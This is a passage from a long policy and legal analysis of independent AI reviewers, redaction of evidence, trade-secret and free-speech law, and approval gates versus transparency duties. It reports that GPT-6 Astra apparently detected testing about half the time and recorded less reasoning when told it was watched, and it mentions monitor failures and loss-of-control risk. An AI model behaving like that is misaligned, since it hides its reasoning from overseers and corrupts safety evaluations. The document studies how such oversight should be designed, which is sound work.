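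Transluce's terms would have kept this finding from the public if the new model was for internal use only. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the reviewers could have published an overall conclusion about risk and said that it depended on redacted evidence, but the company could have removed both detection rates.

### Secrecy as a way to slow the race

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions in November. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would be commercially sensitive. He said it could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

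The argument deserves weight because publication could cause the harm even if every reader had good intentions. A method that speeds up AI research helps any developer that adopts it, including one with poor safeguards. By contrast, publishing an ordinary security flaw usually helps defenders once the company has fixed it.

But McCandlish's two reasons support the same redaction, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret and was preparing to sell shares. It may have redacted exactly the right passages, but no one else had the power to decide. The draft clause would let Anthropic make the commercial argument under the first ground. It could make the safety argument under the second if the help to others was specific enough to risk mass harm. An examiner would then decide which passages qualified.

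Keeping evidence secret for safety reasons makes a review harder to check. Caroline Siegel-Singh, quoted earlier on funding, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. For the most sensitive evidence, a second review team inside the developer could read the first team's unredacted report, repeat some of the analysis and publish whether it agreed. Readers would then depend on two independent judgements instead of one, without any new details reaching competitors.

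### Trade secrets and compensation

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because others do not know it. Even a failed experiment can qualify, since a competitor could save money by not repeating it. The owner can sue someone who publishes a secret in breach of a duty of confidentiality. Congress could exempt reviewers from such suits. A state could not override the federal act, so reviewers acting under a state law would have to persuade a court that following the state's procedure breached no duty.

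In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation for taking property can cover trade secrets as well as land. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The agency could disclose some of the data and use it in considering competitors' applications. The court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

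- **Before October 1972**, the law on pesticides did not promise confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable basis to expect it. Disclosure was not a taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets. Disclosing such data could be a taking that required compensation.
- **After September 1978**, the law told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those terms in exchange for registration, so disclosure was not a taking.

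The court also ruled that Monsanto could not block disclosure in advance if it could sue the government for compensation afterwards. The government would therefore probably have to pay compensation for a mistake in a federal AI law, and the sum could be very large if a court had to put a value on a leading developer's training methods.

A law that announces its publication rules early would be easier to defend under *Monsanto*, because companies would have less reason to expect secrecy for methods they develop later. But the company in that case received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, and AI developers need no comparable licence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to hand over to the government, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary freedom to sell produce as a benefit of that kind. A federal appeals court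 applied similar reasoning in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it stopped Massachusetts from requiring tobacco companies to submit ingredient lists that the state might publish.

An older decision gives legislatures more room to require disclosure about products on sale. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas rule on labelling syrup, holding that a manufacturer has no right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them. A developer that sells access to a model would struggle to argue that the model's failure rate is wholly private. The case offers less support for publishing details of a model that the developer never sells.

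These cases are a good reason to redact real trade secrets while publishing safety results. Similarly, the 1978 pesticide law generally allowed disclosure of health and safety data but protected manufacturing processes unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The draft clause would probably survive a challenge more easily if it included the same exception for unreasonable risks and a right to claim compensation. Publishing that a monitor failed takes much less from a company than publishing its training recipe, though no court has decided a case like this.

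Giving the full text to a regulator creates less risk because it does not make the secret public. However, the promise of confidentiality would strengthen the company's property claim, as it did for Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. A drafter should therefore state every exception at the start, such as a power to warn the public about an urgent danger, because a legislature that promised complete secrecy and later allowed disclosure might have to compensate the company.

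Reviewers could object to the redactions on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court ruled in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984) that a court could stop a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through compulsory disclosure in a lawsuit. The same reasoning would probably support narrow limits on publishing what reviewers learn through compulsory access, particularly if they could still publish anything they learned elsewhere.

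### Paying and assigning reviewers

A reviewer with a right to publish may still soften its wording if the developer decides whether to hire it again. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on licensed verifiers, so Freedman was also defending his organisation's proposal. But the conflict of interest he described exists under any system in which the developer chooses and pays its reviewer.

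| Who pays | Who chooses | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Faculty at Anthropic | A critical report can cost the reviewer future business |
| Reviewer, from donations or its own funds | Both must agree | METR; Transluce's pilot | Funds may run out, and the developer can decline to invite the reviewer again |
| Common fund | Developer | A possible form of Siegel-Singh's proposal | The developer can still look for a lenient reviewer |
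| Common fund | Public body | A possible form of the same proposal | The public body may choose badly or face political pressure |
| Government | Government | Resident bank and nuclear inspectors | The government must recruit scarce specialists and can cut their budget |

METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but they give it access and let it use their models for free, including for research and engineering. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. If a permanent review team costs $10 million a year, as in the earlier example, that money could pay for seven teams for a year. It could not support a compulsory system for long, and a law cannot require donors to give.

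A common fund would give reviewers steadier income, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable reviewer unless someone else made the choice. Under a stricter version, the regulator would keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign one to each developer for up to three years. The developer could object to a security risk or a conflict of interest, but not to a reviewer's previous conclusions. Random assignment would be harder to manipulate, but it might send biological weapons specialists to study agent monitoring, so the regulator would first have to match reviewers to the work.

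A developer's power to reject individual members of a reviewer's staff needs similar limits. Transluce employees who work in OpenAI's offices need the company's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company could use them to exclude a persistent critic. A developer should have to give its reason for rejecting someone, and the examiner should be able to overrule the rejection.

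Conflicts can also come from business the reviewer hopes to win. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may do useful technical work, but a law should not count work done mainly for the developer's staff as independent review. Reviewers could disclose all payments, investments and talks about jobs or acquisitions, and a serious conflict could disqualify them for two years.

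The companies' proposal to stop evaluators from working at two developers at once would reduce leaks, but it would also shrink an already small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could study only one developer at a time and would depend more on that developer for access. Applying the rule to individuals instead would let separate teams work at different developers, if they kept confidential files apart and did not discuss them with each other.

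## June to December 2026: approval powers return, and how they differ from transparency duties

A reviewer who can see everything and publish freely still cannot stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. After SB 1047 was vetoed in 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois let developers decide whether to release a model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company had supported the disclosure laws in all three states, wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block models.

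### From disclosure to blocking

In his June essay, Amodei explained why he had previously asked for less. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules. By 2026 he thought the evidence was clear, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure.

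Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and protect it from political favouritism.

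Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Of the five invented developers discussed earlier, it would cover the same three as the two-out-of-three rule. Each covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and, within six months of the law taking effect, hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

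Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the essay on 10 June. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to the company's account, relayed by Aydoğan Ağlarcı in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the government did not explain the security concern in detail in its letter, and officials described one way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards only orally. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that other public models could do the same thing without the trick. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

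Officials used export control law to take a model off the market without any AI statute, and Anthropic says it could not tell what it had to fix. Its account does not prove that the order was wrong, because the government may have had evidence it did not share.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would combine outside inspection with a power to block. He still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wanted the industry to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe his five principles:

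1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as for public release. It discloses serious incidents and shares important sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for biological, cybersecurity and other national security risks, and for loss of control. The government can block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. These decisions must follow "a well-defined administrative process".
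3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives independent evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops its own successors without human involvement. To prevent this, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A regulator can extend the wait.
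5. **Pacing.** The government can block training or deployment if a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting the corresponding standards of safety and security.

The June proposal let the government act against deployment. The November principles extend this to training and internal use, so an official could stop a model before anyone outside the company had used it. The second and fifth principles both include the power to block, but on different grounds. Under the second, an official could block a model only if it presented an unacceptable risk. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the fifth as tying the pace of development to progress on safeguards, so a company could fail it even if no test had revealed a specific danger.

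Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, whereas the FRONTIER Act restricts new state duties. Under his proposal, companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care.

Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It also plans to test a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

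*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals received a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". thezvi supports most of them but doubts that risk assessments or tests would have any force. A company determined to evade the rules could write a report that satisfied the law but disclosed little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything a Democratic Congress enacted.

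### OpenAI's essay, the White House reviews and a proposed ban

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) becomes relative to humans. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

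OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Embedded evaluators could run that code, so a right of access would help even if companies set the limits by agreement.

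The essay does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Diario TI notes that Amodei wants the law to decide, while OpenAI relies on agreement between developers. Unless someone enforces it, OpenAI's threshold is a promise to accept an approval requirement.

The White House has taken a third approach. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft from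 May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

Officials finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, says the tests are classified, open-weight models are exempt, and a company's own employees face limits on using a model during the 30 days. Semafor quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The scheme imposes no legal duty to wait, but a company that depends on federal contracts, or remembers what happened to Fable 5, may not feel free to refuse. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute was more favourable, calling the order "a step in the right direction" in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Trump's new AI executive order*, though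 he worried about vague criteria for choosing which models to review.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. Unlike an approval gate, a ban does not let a developer earn permission by passing a safety test. Someone still has to decide whether a planned model would count as superintelligent before training finishes, when there is no complete model to test. Inspectors with access to training plans and partly trained models would make such a ban easier to enforce.

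### Five tests, applied to four clauses

A clause can work as an approval gate without mentioning approval. Five questions help to identify one:

1. Who decides whether the model goes ahead?
2. Does anything have to wait?
3. What happens if the reviewer is late or silent?
4. What follows a bad finding?
5. Can a developer comply if it has already published the weights?

The answer to the third question often matters most. Amodei writes that the government should be able to block a model. This could mean that a company may proceed unless the government objects, or that it must wait until the government agrees. His comparison with the FAA suggests the second, because an airline cannot fly passengers in an uncertified type of aircraft. If the agency has too few staff to review a model in time, the company could proceed under the first reading but would have to wait under the second.

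The four clauses below are invented. All of them apply to large developers only.

An inspection clause would require a developer to give reviewers continuous access to its models, staff and records, and would require the reviewers to publish a report every three months. A licence clause would bar a developer from releasing a model until the authority certifies that its risks are acceptable. A report-first clause would bar release until a reviewer has filed a report on the model with the regulator. Under a suspension clause, if a reviewer declared that access to a model or its records was incomplete, the developer would have to stop all use of the model until the reviewer declared that access was complete.

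| Test | Inspection | Licence | Report first | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Developer | Authority | Developer, but the reviewer controls the earliest date | Reviewer, once access is in dispute |
| What must wait? | Nothing | Release | Release | All use after the reviewer's declaration |
| What if the reviewer or authority is silent? | The developer proceeds | The model stays unreleased | The model stays unreleased | A suspended model stays suspended |
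| What follows a bad finding? | Publication | Refusal | Filing, after which the developer may release | Nothing, unless access is incomplete |
| Can the developer comply after publishing weights? | Yes | Not for that model; it must get the certificate first | Not for that model; it must wait for the report first | No, because it cannot stop use of the copies |

The inspection clause is a transparency duty and the licence clause is an approval power. The other two clauses look like transparency duties because neither lets an official reject a model as too dangerous.

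#### The report that must come first

The report-first clause lets a developer release a model even if the report is damning, but not before the report is written, so whoever writes it controls the release date. Suppose a model is ready on day 0 and the review will take 40 days, but an incident at another company occupies the reviewers for the first 50. The developer has to wait until day 90, although nobody has found anything wrong. If the reviewers resign or run out of money, it may wait indefinitely. A hostile reviewer could also delay the release by repeatedly asking for more tests.

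A small change to the clause would prevent this by letting the developer proceed 30 days after giving the reviewers access, whether or not they had filed. That would still impose a short wait, but no reviewer could extend it. SB 53 avoids the problem by having the developer write its own report and publish it when it releases the model.

#### The suspension for missing access

The suspension clause does not require the reviewer to find that the model is dangerous or that the developer hid anything on purpose, even though it seems to punish obstruction. Access does need some enforcement, but complete access is impossible when records no longer exist. Records of some agent activity were missing in the Hugging Face investigation, so a suspension until access was complete could never have ended in that case.

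Its supporters could reply that a fine is too weak. Suppose the large closed developer in the earlier example earns a quarter of its $12 billion annual revenue from one model. Suspending that model would cost the developer about $8.2 million a day, nearly seven times the maximum daily fine of $1.2 million under the draft access clause. The developer would answer the reviewer's requests faster under that threat. But a legislature could apply the same pressure with a larger fine and let a court decide whether the developer had broken the law. Hospitals and other customers could then keep using the model during a dispute over logs.

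An open-weight developer could not stop people from using the published copies, so it would stay in breach however fully it cooperated. A fine for withholding records can apply equally to open and closed developers, because both can hand them over.

The answers to the same questions differ across Amodei's principles. Requiring embedded evaluators is a transparency duty, and so is requiring a risk assessment, provided the company can start training as soon as it finishes its own assessment. The 60-to-90-day wait is a delay that requires no one's approval, but it becomes an approval power if the regulator can extend it without limit. The remaining two principles give the government power over training and release, and his outline doesn't specify what happens if the government does not respond.

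### Free-speech law

The distinction also matters under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that blocks speech before publication. A compelled disclosure rule makes someone give information they would rather keep private. Courts can strike down either, but they are much more suspicious of prior restraints.

#### Prior restraint on publishing a model

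In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. It accepted that the government might still block publication of some facts, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

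Some licensing can survive under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court said that such a board must, within a short fixed time, either grant the licence or go to court. If it goes to court, it must prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide quickly. If publishing a model counts as speech covered by these rules, the licence clause above would probably fail, because it has no deadline and never requires the authority to go to court. The report-first clause has the same weakness.

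Whether publishing weights is speech remains unsettled, and the closest cases are about ordinary software:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision does not bind anyone.
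- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government's interest in what the code does could justify some regulation.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order was lawful because it targeted what the program did, not what it communicated.

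Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. A programmer can learn from source code by reading it, but nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers. Still, researchers publish weights for others to study, and others do learn from them. A court that followed *Corley* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing biological attacks would easily be important enough, but the government would find it harder to show that the rule was narrow enough if it covered every model above a compute threshold.

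In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works because of the danger of publishing it. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. A court might similarly block the release of a model that could help design a pathogen, but the government would need evidence about that particular model.

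A rule on training or internal use doesn't restrict publication, so a prior-restraint claim against it would be weaker. A rule on selling access to a hosted model falls in between, and the claim against it would depend partly on whether the model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge was not prepared to hold, early in the case, that a chatbot's output was speech, but other judges may disagree.

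#### Compelled disclosure

The Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual statements in lawyers' advertisements in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under that decision, the statement must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts accept purposes besides preventing deception, such as telling shoppers where meat comes from. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test to a California law that made some pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortion.

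More recent cases concern technology companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court found that California probably could not make companies write reports on the risk that children would encounter harmful content online. Both laws required companies to express views on contested subjects.

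A law that requires an AI developer to publish its incident count or test scores is therefore legally safer than one that requires an opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe. Courts might still treat a catastrophic risk assessment as technical, like a chemical company's safety report, because it concerns the developer's own product and not other people's speech, but the cases do not settle the question.

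A right of access creates less of a free-speech problem because it requires a developer to open records and systems to a reviewer, who writes the report, rather than to speak to the public. However, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require a developer to publish a redacted copy of an outside report, and a developer might argue that this makes it distribute somebody else's opinion of it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility send out a critic's newsletter with its bills. The state would answer that a compliance report is not a political newsletter, but a drafter can avoid the argument by letting the reviewer or the regulator publish the report.

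### The case for a power to stop

Defenders of approval powers say that a reviewer's finding changes little if no one has the power to act on it. In May, when the White House was still considering its reviews, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Drug companies, for example, cannot sell a medicine just because they have let someone examine the trial results.

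OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is a more recent example. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The inspection clause would allow this, but under the licence clause the authority could not have certified the model on that evidence.

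A reviewer's finding is sometimes enough to get a problem fixed, as when Anthropic fixed the monitoring gap that METR had found. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and the repair was quick. A company has more reason to dispute a finding that could lead to a delay costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei himself warns about competition, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk.

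The argument is even stronger for published weights, because nobody can take them back. A report that appears two weeks after the weights are published can warn people but cannot restrict access. Publishing weights is therefore the best candidate for required approval before release. Developers also have their strongest free-speech defence here, so a law requiring approval would need to be narrow.

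### The case against a gate

The objection that regulation entrenches large companies is stronger against release approval than against inspection. Inspection costs a new competitor money, but an approval body can keep its product off the market. If an agency relies on experts from the leading developers to write its tests, those developers' methods may become the standard that everyone else has to meet.

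The second worry is delay. In his June essay, Amodei complains that American and European drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to handle a new drug, and warns that AI discoveries could overwhelm them. He thinks AI itself needs more caution than its medical uses. These views are consistent, but they leave open how a new AI agency would avoid the same backlog. Even a 90-day review could take up much of the time a model stays competitive.

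Critics also fear arbitrary refusals. Anthropic describes the Fable 5 order as one, and others would be hard to challenge because the White House has not published its criteria. Amodei proposes a defined procedure, which would help if courts could review decisions quickly, but would help less if an agency classified its reasons. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, such as one that concentrates power in a few companies. They start by recommending that the government and public get more visibility into automated AI research. They do not rule out later restrictions, and think companies might need to redirect their research if it passed a defined danger threshold.

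The scientific objection is that tests are too unreliable for a yes-or-no decision. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described AI risk management as in its infancy and warned that premature rules could be badly designed. He preferred to let companies try rough commitments and improve them. The doubts about Astra's behaviour under test suggest that some problems have become harder since then.

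Suppose that an authority tests 1,000 models over many years and that 20 are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The authority blocks 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. It also approves four dangerous models, which may then get less scrutiny because they have an official certificate.

Whether it is worth blocking about six safe models for every dangerous one depends on the costs. If blocking a safe model costs $1 billion, the 98 false alarms cost $98 billion. Preventing 16 dangerous releases is worth that only if each would have caused more than about $6.1 billion in harm on average. A serious engineered pandemic would cause far more harm than that, while most software attacks would cause less. On these assumptions, requiring approval before release is justified for a few extreme dangers but not for ordinary harms.

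Nobody knows the error rates. Defenders of transparency duties can argue that reviewers should first spend several years inside companies, comparing test results with what models later do. Supporters of gates can reply that Amodei reasoned this way in 2024 and now thinks the time has run out. The two sides disagree largely about how soon a model could cause a catastrophe, because spending a few more years gathering evidence is useful only if no catastrophe happens in that time.

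The default also matters more when tests cannot show whether a model is safe, because an approval requirement then stops the release and a transparency duty allows it. An authority that required proof of safety might approve nothing, while one that required proof of danger before blocking a release might have approved Astra.

### Reviewers who report and an authority that may act

A legislature can give inspection and the power to stop a model to different bodies, as the US does in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, but the FAA, not the board, can ground aircraft. Amodei mentions only the FAA in his comparison, although embedded evaluators would be more like the board. The FRONTIER Act divides the work similarly between its verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce, and in the EU the Commission has the power to stop a model.

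The illustrative clause below would add a narrow power to the draft access and publication clauses. Its time limits are invented.

> A reviewer who finds evidence that a model presents an imminent risk of mass death or comparable harm shall send it to the authority and the developer within one working day. The authority may order the developer to stop a specified activity for up to ten working days. The order ends after that period unless a court extends it, and the authority must prove the risk. The authority shall give the developer written reasons for the order and publish as much of them as is safe. A developer shall give the authority 30 days' notice before publishing the weights of a model that meets a defined danger threshold. If no order is in force when the 30 days end, the developer may publish. A reviewer may not order a suspension, and a dispute over access is not a ground for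 one.

The authority decides first, and then the court. Ordinary releases do not have to wait, and if the authority does not respond, the developer can proceed. A bad finding stops a release only if the authority can prove that the danger is extreme. An open-weight developer can comply because the wait comes before publication. The wait ends automatically, but it still briefly holds up release, and a court would have to decide whether 30 days is short enough under *Freedman*.

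This arrangement addresses much of the complaint about arbitrary refusals. It does less about the weak science of testing, because the authority would often have to either act on uncertain tests or not act. Since the clause puts the burden of proof on the authority, adopting it means accepting that some dangerous models will be released. Someone who thinks the first serious failure could kill millions would reverse that burden, at least for the release of model weights.

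The separation may also be less complete inside a company. Employees who know that a reviewer's report can lead to an order may speak almost as cautiously as if the reviewer could issue one. The high threshold for an order should reduce this fear, since most monitoring failures will never come near it. Reviewers might also soften a finding to avoid causing a shutdown, or exaggerate one to prompt the authority to act. If they send their evidence with their conclusion, the authority can judge for itself.

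An authority can also fail by doing nothing, especially if the government wants its country's developers to succeed. The reviewers' right to publish is then the main safeguard, because it lets the public ask why officials ignored a warning. The law could require the authority to answer each referral in writing within five working days, even if it decides not to act.

Combining the right of access and the power to stop a model in one bill is politically risky, because a veto like that of SB 1047 would block both. A legislature could pass them as separate bills. A single bill could instead provide that the access clauses remain in force if a court strikes down the restrictions on publishing weights.
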